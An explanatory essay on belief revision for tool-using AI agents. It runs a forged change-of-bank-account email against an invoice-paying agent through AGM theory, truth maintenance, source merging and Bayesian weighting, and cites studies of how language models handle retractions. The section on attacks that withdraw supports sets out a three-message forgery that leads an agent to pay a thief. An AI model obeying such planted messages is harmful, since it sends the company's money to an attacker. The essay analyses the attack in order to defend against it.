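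An entrenchment ordering determines which old beliefs the agent gives up, but not whether it accepts the new one. If we put *p* in place of *q* in the contraction rule, *p* survives its own removal only if *p* < (*p* ∨ *p*), which is impossible because a statement cannot rank below itself. So as long as the success postulate requires the agent to accept every input, ranking the sources of its old beliefs does not protect those beliefs from a new report that contradicts them. Minimality also gives the lowest rank to everything the agent does not yet believe. The claim that the account is 9026 therefore has the same rank before the agent accepts it, whether it came from the supplier's bank or from a stranger.

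Almeida and Casals add that a new input overrides entrenched beliefs but loses that priority once it joins the belief set, which has no internal way to mark where a belief came from.

An agent can keep success, the rule that new input is always accepted, and still benefit from a ranking if its input is only that the mail search returned 9026. The ranking then determines whether the agent gives up its trust in the register or in the mail. Most theorists who wanted to protect established beliefs gave up success instead.

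### Screening the input

The simplest such theory is David Makinson's screened revision (1997). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the agent has a set of potential core beliefs, and the ones it actually holds are immune to revision. If an input is consistent with these core beliefs, the agent revises its beliefs to accept the input and keeps all the core beliefs. Otherwise it ignores the input.

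If the core contains the register's entry, *a*, the agent ignores the message that the register is out of date. But a forger who expects this can write that the supplier now *also* accepts payment at 9026. The agent will believe this message because it is consistent with *a*. The agent will reject it only if the core also contains the statement that the supplier has no other account, and a register that just lists an account number doesn't include that statement.

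Credibility-limited revision, which Hansson, Fermé, Cantwell and Falappa introduced in 2001, replaces the protected core with a set *C* of credible statements. If *p* is in *C*, the agent revises by *p* as usual, and if not, its beliefs stay as they are. Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, gives the postulates for a later version of the theory. Success is replaced by relative success, which requires that after the revision the agent either believes *p* or has exactly the beliefs it had before. If the agent would accept a statement, it would also accept anything the statement implies. If it would accept neither *p* nor *q*, it would not accept "*p* or *q*".

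Sauerwald's list also includes vacuity, under which the agent accepts any statement that fits with what it already believes. This is a serious gap for our purposes, because the theory protects only established beliefs from bad sources. If the register has no entry yet for a new supplier, a forged message with an account number contradicts nothing, so the agent believes it.

A more basic difficulty with ranking sources is that *C* is a set of statements. "The account is 9026" is either in *C* or not, so the theory can't treat it as credible when it comes from the supplier's bank but not when it comes from a stranger. Extensionality, which requires the agent to treat equivalent inputs alike, also rules this out, because two copies of a sentence are equivalent whoever sent them. To rank sources, the agent needs a separate *C* for each source or has to include the source in the statement.

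### Half-credible reports

In the theories so far, the agent either believes the message or ignores it. A later version adds a level in between. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, credit it to independent work by Marco Garapa and Giacomo Bonanno. This version uses a set *H* of highly credible statements and a set *L* of half-credible ones. When *p* is half-credible, the agent keeps only the beliefs it would have whether or not it accepted *p*, which amounts to contracting by ¬*p*. If the agent believed ¬*p*, it gives up that belief without adopting *p*.

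| Credibility of the message | Resulting beliefs | Account the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| In *H* | *K* ∗ *p* | 9026 |
| In *L* | (*K* ∗ *p*) ∩ *K* | Neither |
| In neither set | *K* | 4471 |

In the middle row, the agent started out believing that only 4471 is valid. If it had accepted the message, it would have ended up believing that only 9026 is valid. Both beliefs imply that exactly one of the two numbers is valid. The agent is left with only that shared belief, so it cannot pay until it learns more. If *L* is empty, the theory reduces to the credibility-limited revision of 2001.

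Garapa and colleagues show how to obtain the levels from nested spheres of possible worlds, with the agent's current beliefs at the centre and less plausible worlds further out. The agent accepts a statement if the nearest world in which it is true lies within an inner boundary. If that world lies between the inner and outer boundaries, the agent gives up its contrary belief without accepting the statement. If it lies beyond the outer boundary, the agent ignores the statement. Credibility therefore still depends on how far-fetched the content is. A change of bank is an ordinary event, so a forged notice of one would rate as fairly credible.

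An agent can also accept part of a message. In selective revision, it replaces the input *p* with a weaker statement *f*(*p*), usually one that *p* implies, and revises its beliefs with that instead. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) extends this idea to reports that the world has changed, which is how the supplier's message is worded. The standard theory of such reports also requires the agent to accept them, because it assumes the change really happened. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, the robot can move it but not fill it. Earlier credibility-limited theories would make the agent either discard the possibility that the cup is broken or conclude that, if it is broken, it stays where it was. Aravanis and Koutras's theory lets the agent conclude that a broken cup ends up on the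 table, unfilled.

The supplier's message has two parts as well. An agent might believe that the supplier has stopped using account 4471 but want better evidence that 9026 belongs to the supplier. It would then pay neither account. In case F, it would hold a false belief about 4471, and a genuine payment would be late, but the thief would get nothing.

### Merging several sources

Belief merging fits an agent with three tool returns more naturally than revision theory does, because it starts from several sources rather than from one body of beliefs and one new statement. *Morphologic for knowledge dynamics* (2018) defines the usual form of merging, which takes one formula from each source, together with integrity constraints that the result has to satisfy. In this form, all sources are equally reliable and none has strict precedence.

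Weighting the sources removes the assumption that they are equally reliable. Suppose the integrity constraint is that exactly one of the two accounts is valid. The penalty for each possible answer is the total weight of the sources that contradict it, and the answer with the lowest penalty wins. Let the weights of the register, the invoice reader and the mail be *r*, *i* and *m*.

| Answer | Register (4471) | Invoice reader (4471) | Mail (9026) | Total |
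|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 0 | 0 | *m* | *m* |
| 9026 | *r* | *i* | 0 | *r* + *i* |

With equal weights, 4471 wins by 2 to 1, which is a majority vote. A fixed ranking with the register on top corresponds to making *r* greater than the sum of all the other weights, so that the other sources cannot outvote the register even if they all agree.

Liberatore (2021), in *Merging with unknown reliability*, argues that an agent that doesn't know how reliable its tools are should not weight them equally. In an example, two sources grade three scenarios from 0 (most likely) to 3 (least likely). The first source gives scenarios A, B and C the grades 3, 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 3. With equal weights the totals are 3, 2 and 3, so B is judged most likely. If the agent then learns that the first source is twice as reliable as the second, the totals become 6, 3 and 3, and B is level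 with C. The agent now knows more about its sources but has a less definite conclusion, because it was not justified in choosing B alone in the first place.

Liberatore's alternative is to consider every possible set of weights and accept only what holds under all of them. In the example, the agent starts with all three scenarios possible, and the news about the first source rules out A. For the invoice, 4471 wins under some weights and 9026 wins whenever *m* is greater than *r* + *i*, so the agent can conclude only that one of the two accounts is valid, as it did with half-credibility.

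With this kind of merging, a forger gains nothing by sending the same message a thousand times, because the agent has to consider the possibility that the mailbox deserves a thousandth of the weight of the other sources. Genuine agreement doesn't count either, so the invoice reader's support for 4471 adds nothing until the agent knows something about how reliable the reader is. Liberatore accepts this consequence.

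An agent can sometimes learn about its sources' reliability from their reports. In *Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment* (2016), Liberatore proposes that the agent assume an order of reliability, merge the reports accordingly and compare the result with the original reports. If the agent assumed that a source was completely reliable but the result rejects part of that source's report, the agent can rule out the assumed order. A company usually already knows a good deal about its own register, though, so it doesn't need to infer the register's reliability from the reports alone.

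### When the lower source is right

The main objection to a fixed ranking is that it rejects true corrections. In case T the supplier has changed banks, and the agent keeps paying 4471 however many genuine notices arrive by mail. The register can also be wrong, and a ranking that protects it keeps its errors in place. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle, 2021) argues that an agent's initial beliefs may not all be reasonable, since some come from unreliable sources such as sensors.

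A defender can answer that the supplier's notice should go to the clerk who maintains the register. Once the clerk has checked it and changed the entry, the agent pays 9026 under its existing policy. This works if the clerk is quick, but payments due before the change go to the wrong account. It also requires that the agent never edit the register because of a message, since it would then treat an unchecked claim from the mailbox as if it had the register's authority.

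Ranking sources separately for each subject reduces the damage. *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) labels each report with the agent that made it and represents trust by dividing the possible states of the world into groups. The receiving agent trusts the sender to tell the groups apart, but not to distinguish states within a group. A doctor and a jeweller get different divisions, so the agent can believe each of them in their own field. With the company's mail, the agent could believe a colleague about a delivery date or an approval. Two states that differed only in the supplier's bank account would fall in the same group, so the agent would learn nothing about the account from the message. This is better than distrusting the mailbox on everything, but it doesn't help with the invoice in case T, because the disputed fact belongs to the subject on which the register ranks higher.

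The company can also let a rank expire. Sauerwald and colleagues allow the set of statements that an agent would accept to change as its beliefs change, and they do not require existing beliefs to belong to that set. In their example, the agent becomes more cautious. It starts out open-minded about how many humps a camel called Karl has, may accept that he has two, and afterwards refuses to believe that he has none. A company could do the reverse and let an entry lose its protection a year after a clerk last confirmed it. The true correction would then be accepted if it arrived late enough, but so would a forged one. The supplier may also change banks a week after the clerk's check, in which case the true correction would still be rejected.

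An explanation could also raise a report's standing. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) consider someone who hears that a five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. The claim is hard to believe until one learns that the King visited a local school. Standard credibility-limited revision cannot represent this, because it requires every part of a credible story to be credible alone. Booth and Varzinczak drop that requirement. An agent with such a policy could reject a notice about 9026 that came without explanation, but accept it alongside news that another company had bought the supplier. Since the forger can invent a takeover, the news would have to come from a source that the agent ranks above the mailbox.

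The middle level is the most useful of these replies, because it is the only one that avoids a wrong payment in both T and F. If the agent treats every mailed change of account as half-credible, it holds the payment and pays neither account. The company with 20 real and 2 mistaken announcements a year would have to resolve 22 holds, plus one for each forgery, and a few telephone calls a month are worth making to avoid losing a payment. The case for holding is weaker where delay does harm, and anyone who can write to the mailbox can stop a payment by sending a message. Two-level revision also specifies only what to stop believing, so the agent can't end the hold by itself, and someone still has to find out which account is right.

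## The view that an agent should keep track of its reasons

An agent that finds 4471 in the register may conclude that it should pay 4471 and that last month's payment to 4471 reached the supplier. If a clerk then discovers that the register entry was a typing error, the agent should reconsider both conclusions but keep its belief about the due date, which came from the invoice. An agent that has stored its conclusions without their reasons can't tell which ones depended on the register, so it has to keep them all or start again.

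Defenders of this view want the agent to store each belief with the reasons for it. Jon Doyle, whose 1979 program was the starting point for many later ones, wrote that systems that do this use records of past inferences "to trace the consequences of initial changes". He added that the items stored need not be beliefs, so a decision to make a payment can have recorded reasons too.

The records also help when a correction turns out to be wrong. An agent that follows last-write-wins has overwritten 4471 with 9026 and must query its tools again to recover the old number. An agent that recorded its reasons still has the old conclusion and the inference behind it, and can restore both once it stops believing the message.

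### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) divides the work between two programs. A problem solver draws conclusions, and a truth maintenance system records how the solver reached them and determines which ones still hold. De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) summarizes the design.

The system creates a node for each belief and attaches justifications to it. The usual kind of justification consists of two lists of other nodes, an inlist and an outlist. It is valid when every node on its inlist is labeled IN and every node on its outlist is labeled OUT. A node is IN if it has at least one valid justification and OUT otherwise. OUT means only that the system has no valid reason for the belief, not that the belief is false.

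The outlist lets the agent believe something by default. The agent may accept the register's number unless it has a reason to think the register is out of date, so "register out of date" goes on the outlist. A node that records what a tool returned needs no further support, so its justification has two empty lists and the node is IN as soon as the result arrives. The table gives the other justifications in the invoice case.

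| Node | Inlist | Outlist | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account is 4471 | Register returned 4471 | Register out of date | Valid | Invalid |
| Account is 4471 | Invoice reader returned 4471 | Invoice out of date | Valid | Valid |
| Pay 4471 | Account is 4471 | None | Valid | Valid |
| Register out of date | Mail search returned the message | Message unreliable | Invalid | Valid |
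| Account is 9026 | Mail search returned the message | Message unreliable | Invalid | Valid |
| Pay 9026 | Account is 9026 | None | Invalid | Valid |

When the message arrives, the system relabels the network. Nothing yet supports "message unreliable", so that node is OUT and "register out of date" becomes IN. The register's result therefore no longer justifies "account is 4471", but that node remains IN because the invoice reader's result still justifies it. "Pay 4471", which depends on that node, also remains IN. If the invoice had no account number, both nodes would have gone OUT.

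"Pay 9026" is now IN as well. Suppose the agent knows that the supplier has only one account. The problem solver then adds a node for the contradiction, with the two account nodes on its inlist, and marks it as one that must not be IN. The system then backtracks, following the justifications from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it. An assumption is any node whose current justification depends on something being OUT. The two assumptions here are "account is 4471", which depends on the invoice not being out of date, and "account is 9026", which depends on the message not being unreliable.

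The system picks one of these to reject and constructs a reason against it. If it picks 9026, it justifies "message unreliable" by citing both the message's arrival and the belief that the account is 4471. "Account is 9026" goes OUT, and so does "register out of date", which relied on the same message, so the register's result supports 4471 again. If the system picks 4471 instead, it justifies "invoice out of date" in the corresponding way, and "pay 4471" loses its last support.

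The recorded reasons thus reduce the conflict to a choice between two assumptions. To decide between them, the agent still needs a ranking of its sources or an estimate of their reliability.

Backtracking of this kind replaced an earlier method in which a program that hit a contradiction undid its most recent choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the contradiction. De Kleer illustrates the wasted work with a small puzzle involving three two-valued choices. Trying every combination takes 24 computationally demanding calculations. Undoing the latest choice at each contradiction takes 14, and de Kleer shows that 8 of those are easy to avoid.

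### De Kleer's assumption-based system

Doyle's system can consider only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To compare 4471 with 9026, the agent would have to label the network one way, force a change and label it again. De Kleer complains that the only direct way to force a change is to introduce a contradiction, which the problem solver can't remove afterwards.

His own system keeps all the consistent sets at once. It starts from assumptions, which here are decisions to take something for granted, and calls any set of assumptions an environment. A node *n* holds in an environment *E* if it follows from *E* and the recorded justifications *J*:

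*E*, *J* ⊢ *n*.

If a contradiction follows from *E* and *J*, the environment is a "nogood", and the system avoids it and every larger environment that contains it. Each node has a label listing the environments in which it holds. DeCoste (1991) lists the four conditions a label must meet.

- **Consistency.** No environment in the label is a nogood.
- **Soundness.** The node holds in every environment in the label.
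- **Completeness.** Any consistent environment in which the node holds includes at least one environment from the label.
- **Minimality.** No environment in the label includes another.

The invoice case needs three assumptions: the register's entry is current (*R*), the account on the invoice is current (*I*), and the message is true (*M*).

| Node | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Register returned 4471 | {{ }} | Holds whatever the agent assumes |
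| Account is 4471 | {{*R*}, {*I*}} | Either assumption is enough |
| Pay 4471 | {{*R*}, {*I*}} | Inherits the label of the account |
| Account is 9026 | {{*M*}} | Depends on the message alone |
| Pay 9026 | {{*M*}} | Inherits the label of the account |

The nogoods are {*R*, *M*} and {*I*, *M*}, so the largest consistent environments are {*R*, *I*} and {*M*}. The first is correct in case F, where the message is a forgery, and the second is correct in case T, where the supplier really has moved. The agent can work out the consequences of each without giving up the other. A contradiction blocks only inferences that depend on both sides of it, so the agent can keep using the due date in the meantime.

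Labels also show when two reports rely on the same source. Suppose the invoice reader fills in a missing account number by looking it up in the register. Its result then supports 4471 only in {*R*, *I*}, since the register has to be right as well. Minimality removes {*R*, *I*} because {*R*} alone is enough, so the label of "pay 4471" shrinks to {{*R*}}, whereas a majority vote would have counted two sources for 4471.

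De Kleer notes that the labels do not depend on the order in which assumptions, nodes and justifications arrive. A second register query that returns 4471 therefore leaves every label unchanged, and the agent doesn't switch accounts, though it may under the theories of repeated revision.

With *n* assumptions, the method may have to examine as many as 2ⁿ environments. De Kleer still considered the system practical for a thousand assumptions, because most combinations turn out to be inconsistent and the inconsistency can usually be traced to a small subset of the assumptions. He thought it was hard to construct a problem that forced the system to examine every environment. According to Almeida and Casals, the programs written before AGM theory ran well enough to be useful but lacked a systematic account of what makes a revision rational.

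De Kleer designed his system for tasks that call for every solution, and getting it to return fewer takes extra work. An agent with one invoice has to choose a single payment, and the labels {{*R*}, {*I*}} and {{*M*}} don't indicate which assumptions are more likely to be true.

### An attack that only withdraws a support

If an agent gives up beliefs when their reasons fail, a forger can attack the reasons. Instead of claiming that the account is 9026, the forger can write that this morning's register extract came from a test copy and that everyone should disregard it. This message doesn't mention the supplier's bank or account number.

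If the agent accepts it, {*R*} disappears from the label of "pay 4471", leaving only {*I*}. A further message that the supplier is reissuing its invoices and that staff should discard the old ones removes {*I*} too, so the label is empty. The agent has now given up 4471 without accepting any other account, which in AGM theory is a contraction, not a revision.

A filter that compares account numbers finds nothing to compare in either message. The forger can now at least delay any payment. The forger can also then send the number 9026, which no longer contradicts anything the agent believes, so under the vacuity postulate the agent must accept it. The theft takes three messages, and the agent never faces two conflicting account numbers.

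The remedy is to restrict who may withdraw a support. De Kleer's system has a convenient place for the restriction. He advises against deleting a justification directly, because the system may then have to recompute every label. Instead, the problem solver adds an extra assumption to the justification in advance, meaning roughly that the justification has not been defeated, and retracts the justification by contradicting that assumption. Let *W*ᵣ be the assumption that nobody with the authority to do so has withdrawn the register's result, and *W*ᵢ the same for the invoice. The label of "pay 4471" becomes

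{{*R*, *W*ᵣ}, {*I*, *W*ᵢ}}.

A withdrawal is now a claim that needs its own justification, and the company can decide which reports may justify it. A sensible rule is that only the source of a report, or someone with authority over that source, can withdraw it. The clerk who maintains the register could withdraw its entry through the register, and the supplier could withdraw its invoice through a channel the company has already verified. The agent would record the message about the test copy as something the mail search returned, and might ask the clerk about it, but would keep both supports for 4471. An agent that keeps records between jobs needs the same rule for withdrawing them.

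To apply the rule, the agent has to identify senders, because a tool such as the mail search returns messages from many people. If any email could withdraw any other, a stranger could cancel a colleague's genuine warning. The header of a tool message names only the tool, so the agent needs better information about where content came from than it usually gets. The rule also shares two limits with a fixed ranking of sources: the agent must never edit the register based on an email, and in case T a true notice has no effect until the clerk confirms it.

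### Whether models do this unaided

Language models have no explicit network of justifications, but they might reason as if they had one. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with a simple selection task. The user gives the model three candidates with different scores and says that one has priority. The model should choose that candidate, or the highest scorer if none has priority. After the model answers, the user withdraws the statement about priority and asks again.

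Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. B is the right answer at first and remains right after the priority is withdrawn, because it has the highest score. In the matching cases, the priority candidate isn't the highest scorer, so the answer should change. The test set had 1,000 examples of each kind. The ten open-weight models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families.

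Before the withdrawal, the models answered almost perfectly. Afterwards they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. Many had apparently treated the withdrawal of B's priority as the withdrawal of B itself. In one example, two Gemma models said that the winner had the highest score, 774, although the candidate they had just dropped had 837. A model that excludes the former winner and picks the best of the others will be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay the same.

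Results varied widely around the average. Qwen3-32B kept the right answer in 97.8% of the answer-preserving cases, while Qwen3-14B did so in 17.1% and OLMo-3-7B in 0.2%. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 91.1%.

Park and colleagues found a similar gap on FOLIO, a set of logic problems. Accuracy was 30.9% when the answer should have stayed the same and 81.3% when it should have become "unknown". On questions about where a person had moved, the gap was small and reversed. In the logic tasks, two Qwen models confused a missing reason with a disproof. They stated that nothing remaining supported a conclusion and then called the conclusion false, which treats OUT as "false".

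Asking the models to write a brief reason before answering helped most of them. On the selection task, accuracy in the answer-preserving cases rose from 46.7% to 74.5%. Qwen3-14B improved from 17.1% to 97.5%, but Mistral's model only from 5.4% to 9.0%. Accuracy in the answer-changing cases barely changed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current agents normally reason at length before they act, so the 46.7% figure is probably a poor guide to them.

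Instructions helped much less. Park and colleagues told five of the models to judge by the remaining evidence and to keep the earlier answer if it still had support. Averaged over four tasks, this raised answer-preserving accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, while general advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points. On the selection task, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points respectively, so most of the improvement there didn't require any mention of the remaining evidence.

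Fine-tuning greatly improved performance on the task used for training. After training on the selection task, all five models kept at least 98.8% of the answers they should have kept. Training on each of the other tasks raised the average on that task by 31.5 to 53.2 points. But the models trained on the selection task improved by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the others, and on FOLIO they became slightly worse at changing answers that should change. The models may have learned the pattern of each task more than a general habit of checking what evidence remains.

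In these experiments the user withdrew the support legitimately, so the models were right to accept the withdrawal, but they then gave up too much. In the invoice example, a forger might therefore need to attack only one of the two supports. A model that behaves like the weaker ones in these experiments could abandon 4471 after the message about the register, although the invoice still supports it.

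### Truth maintenance outside the model

If a model can't reliably keep track of its reasons, a developer can record them in a separate program. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. When new evidence arrives, a language model classifies its relation to each stored memory, for example as a duplicate, an update or a contradiction. A fixed procedure then follows the links from any replaced memory to the memories that depend on it.

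PACMI uses four labels instead of IN and OUT. In the paper's example, an agent planning a trip learns that a hotel has sold out. The memory that the hotel had rooms becomes "superseded". A claim that relied on it becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". Everything else stays "active". PACMI deletes nothing, so it can still answer questions about the past. It got 100% of such questions right, compared with 42% for a competing system that rewrote old memories in place.

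The test had 100 cases and 300 questions. Each case contained six memories and one new piece of evidence. The questions were about the present, about the past, or based on an outdated fact that the user assumed was still true. PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing system made 29. Most of this advantage came from a component that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without it, PACMI made 50 errors on the 100 questions of that kind.

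Following the links, the part that comes from truth maintenance, mattered much less for the answers. When Wang and colleagues switched it off, errors rose from 3 to 11, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.0574). They suggest the test was too small to need it. With six memories in store and room for five entries in the context, the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. The benchmark's annotations also supplied every dependency, always in the same two-link chain, so the test doesn't show whether the system would work if it had to find the dependencies itself.

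*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the StateGraph paper, gives the example of a user who is free on Friday afternoon, so a review at 3 p.m. seems feasible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The remark doesn't directly contradict the conclusion that the review is feasible, and an agent that updates only the user's availability will still schedule it.

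StateGraph looks for possible dependencies in the conversation, using cues such as the word "because" or a tool call that took one fact as input and produced another. It then prompts a language model to judge whether the dependent belief would still hold if the other one failed and all the remaining evidence stayed the same. The system records a strict dependency if the belief would fail, and a weak one if the belief has other support or would only become uncertain. When a fact changes later, StateGraph invalidates a dependent belief only if the dependency is strict and no independent support has appeared since. PACMI's procedure lacks this check and downgrades everything the links reach.

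Finding the dependencies was the harder part. On 50 cases the researchers wrote themselves, StateGraph found dependencies with an F1 score of 61.7%. F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system reported. StateGraph scored 79.5% at identifying which beliefs a change should invalidate, compared with 64.3% for the researchers' version of CUPMem, an earlier system that also searches for knock-on effects. StateGraph led by 6.9 points when the affected belief was one step away and by 26.0 points when it was three or more steps away.

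The results with parts of the system removed support the main claim of this view. Without propagation, the 79.5% fell to 45.6%. Without the search for other support, it fell to 68.2%, and the rate at which StateGraph wrongly invalidated beliefs rose from 5.2% to 21.0%. However, there were only 10 to 15 cases at each depth, and Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests. The same language model proposes the dependencies, verifies them and looks for other support, so it can make the same mistake at every stage.

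StateGraph should keep "pay 4471" after the message about the test copy if it has recognised the invoice as independent support. It would probably drop 4471 after the message about reissued invoices. StateGraph and PACMI both classify a new observation by how its content relates to the stored records, and neither checks whether the sender has the authority to withdraw those records.

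## The view that reports should be weighed by reliability

An agent that has traced 4471 to the register and the invoice, and 9026 to a single message, still has to choose between them. On the Bayesian view, it should adjust its belief after every report according to how often the source is right. A reliable source counts for more than an unreliable one, but several unreliable sources can outweigh a reliable one if they reached the same answer independently.

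An agent that follows the newest report or a fixed ranking ignores some of this evidence. Weighing the reports also gives the agent a probability, so it can take the stakes into account. For example, a probability high enough to justify paying a small invoice may be too low to justify paying a large one.

### Odds on two accounts

Suppose 4471 and 9026 are the only candidates, and a source of reliability *r* names the right one with probability *r* and the wrong one with probability 1 − *r*. A report of 4471 is then *r*/(1 − *r*) times as likely if 4471 is correct as it is if 9026 is correct. By Bayes' theorem, the report multiplies the odds on 4471 by that ratio:

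odds after = odds before × *r*/(1 − *r*).

Each report of 9026 divides the odds that 4471 is correct by that report's ratio. The table starts from even odds and assumes the sources' errors are independent.

| Report | Reliability | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of 4471 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | Even | 50% |
| Register: 4471 | 0.95 | 19 | 19 to 1 for 4471 | 95% |
| Invoice: 4471 | 0.90 | 9 | 171 to 1 for 4471 | 99.4% |
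| Mail: 9026 | 0.96 | 24 | 7.1 to 1 for 4471 | 88% |
| Second message: 9026 | 0.96 | 24 | 3.4 to 1 for 9026 | 23% |

A reliability of 0.96 is high for an unverified email, but Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that a program that rated statements by their wording gave confidently phrased false claims that score on average.

The order of the reports doesn't affect the final odds, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Querying the register again shouldn't change the odds either, since the agent would only be reading the same entry twice.

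Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each report adds or subtracts its log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that log-odds are the optimal weights for a weighted vote among independent sources of known accuracy, as Zhang (2026) notes in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*. The register and the invoice together have a weight of 5.1, compared with 3.2 for one message and 6.4 for two.

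Age can enter the calculation too. In Singh's memory system, Nous, a belief that receives no new evidence drifts towards uncertainty. If its probability was *p* and there are *n* candidates, then after a time *t* it is

λ*ᵗ* *p* + (1 − λ*ᵗ*)/*n*,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the rate. If 2% of suppliers change banks each year, λ should be about 0.96 for two candidates. A register entry that started at 0.95 would be down to 0.87 after five years and would multiply the odds by 6.5 instead of 19. With the invoice and one message added, the odds on 4471 would be only 2.4 to 1. The formula gives the defender of recency part of what they want, but Singh's benchmark runs never triggered it, so they provide no evidence that it works.

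### The neutral point

With two candidates, a source that is right half the time provides no information, because *r*/(1 − *r*) = 1 when *r* = 0.5. If a source is right less than half the time, its report is evidence against what it claims. For example, if messages about changed accounts were right only 30% of the time, one that named 9026 would multiply the odds in favor of 4471 by about 2.3.

The neutral point is lower when there are more candidates. Suppose there are *n* of them and a mistaken source is equally likely to name any of the *n* − 1 wrong ones. It then names a particular wrong candidate with probability (1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1), so its report multiplies the odds on the candidate it names, against any other, by

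(*n* − 1)*r*/(1 − *r*).

This equals 1 when *nr* = 1, so the neutral point is 1/*n*.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told two small open models how often a predictor was right on questions with four options, then gave them its answer. Both models moved towards that answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than chance, or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift in log-odds by 5.89, but increased it by only 1.46 in a Qwen model and 0.40 in a Gemma model.

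Different sources can give the same wrong account number. If the supplier has moved, the register and the invoice will both show its old account, and a thief who writes twice will give the same number twice. If errors were instead spread evenly over all 10,000 four-digit numbers, two honest sources would almost never make the same mistake, so agreement between the register and the invoice would be very strong evidence. After one contrary message, the odds on 4471 over 9026 would be about 71,000 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. The calculation with two candidates is therefore the better guide here, although it too assumes that the sources err independently.

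### Reports that share an origin

Errors are independent if learning that one source is wrong doesn't make it more likely that another is wrong. Errors in the register and the invoice aren't independent if a single change of bank made both out of date, or if the invoice reader fills in missing numbers from the register. Errors in the two messages aren't independent if the messages have the same author. The table shows the odds under the extreme assumptions.

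| | Invoice independent of register | Invoice reader copied the register |
|---|---|---|
| One message, or two copies of it | 7.1 to 1 for 4471 | 1.3 to 1 for 9026 |
| Two independent messages | 3.4 to 1 for 9026 | 30 to 1 for 9026 |

With one message, the choice of account depends entirely on whether the invoice is independent evidence.

Most reports are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measure dependence by δ, the correlation between one report's being correct and another's. Two reports of equal reliability *r* are then both right with probability *r*² + δ*r*(1 − *r*) and both wrong with probability (1 − *r*)² + δ*r*(1 − *r*). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the reports' joint effect on the odds. For two messages rated 0.96, the ratio is 576 if δ = 0 and 24 if δ = 1. At δ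 = 0.1 it is 170, which almost exactly cancels the 171 from the register and the invoice, so even a slight connection between the two messages is enough to remove the lead they gave 9026.

An agent usually can't detect this correlation from the reports alone. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that sees only the reports can reliably distinguish copies from independent confirmation, since both can produce the same text. In an experiment with synthetic documents, Bara had a language model produce up to 32 reports from one document and combined them as if they were independent. The resulting range of estimates contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32. Grouping similar reports didn't solve the problem, because the number of groups depended heavily on wording and hardly at all on how many origins the reports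 had. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that some language models make the same mistake on their own, treating copies of a report as confirmation.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once, but this can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction on 2,976 puzzles in which two sources made three reports each. The prompt stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were, so each puzzle had an exact answer. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of that answer in all but two puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. The instruction made both models less accurate whenever a source's reports were not complete copies of one another. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to reports that agreed, and the instruction made it less accurate when dependence was weak but more accurate when dependence was strong.

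The best models can therefore do the arithmetic when given the numbers. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact dependence with a verbal description, Opus and Sol came that close in only 319 and 435 of 998 puzzles, as expected, since they no longer had all the numbers the answer depended on. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models' stated probabilities were coherent, but that after a few experiments their beliefs were far from what a Bayesian calculation would give on the same evidence.

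### Updating an agent's memory

Singh tested whether weighing reports makes an agent more accurate, using Nous, a system that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. On questions about three long conversations from LoCoMo, a standard memory benchmark, Nous did no better than a version that used last-write-wins. Singh attributes this result to how rarely these conversations contain contradictory statements from sources of different quality.

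A simulation without a language model supported this explanation. The program received a series of reports about one fact and predicted the fact's current value. When every report had the same reliability *r*, Bayesian updating scored 67.1 and last-write-wins scored 73.5. With equal reliability, the odds depend only on how many reports favour each value, so reports of a true correction have to outnumber the old reports. When the program received each report's true reliability, Bayesian updating scored 100 and last-write-wins scored 74.3.

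Singh then had a language model estimate the reliabilities from the wording of statements. Phrases such as "I think" lowered a statement's score, and words such as "confirmed" raised it. The test had 60 scenarios of five kinds, four of which Singh considered realistic.

| Method | Average of the four realistic kinds | Confident wording on the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating with estimated reliabilities | 100 | 0 |
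| Last-write-wins | 67 | 42 |
| Most frequent value | 46 | 50 |
| Language model that reads every statement | 90 | 17 |

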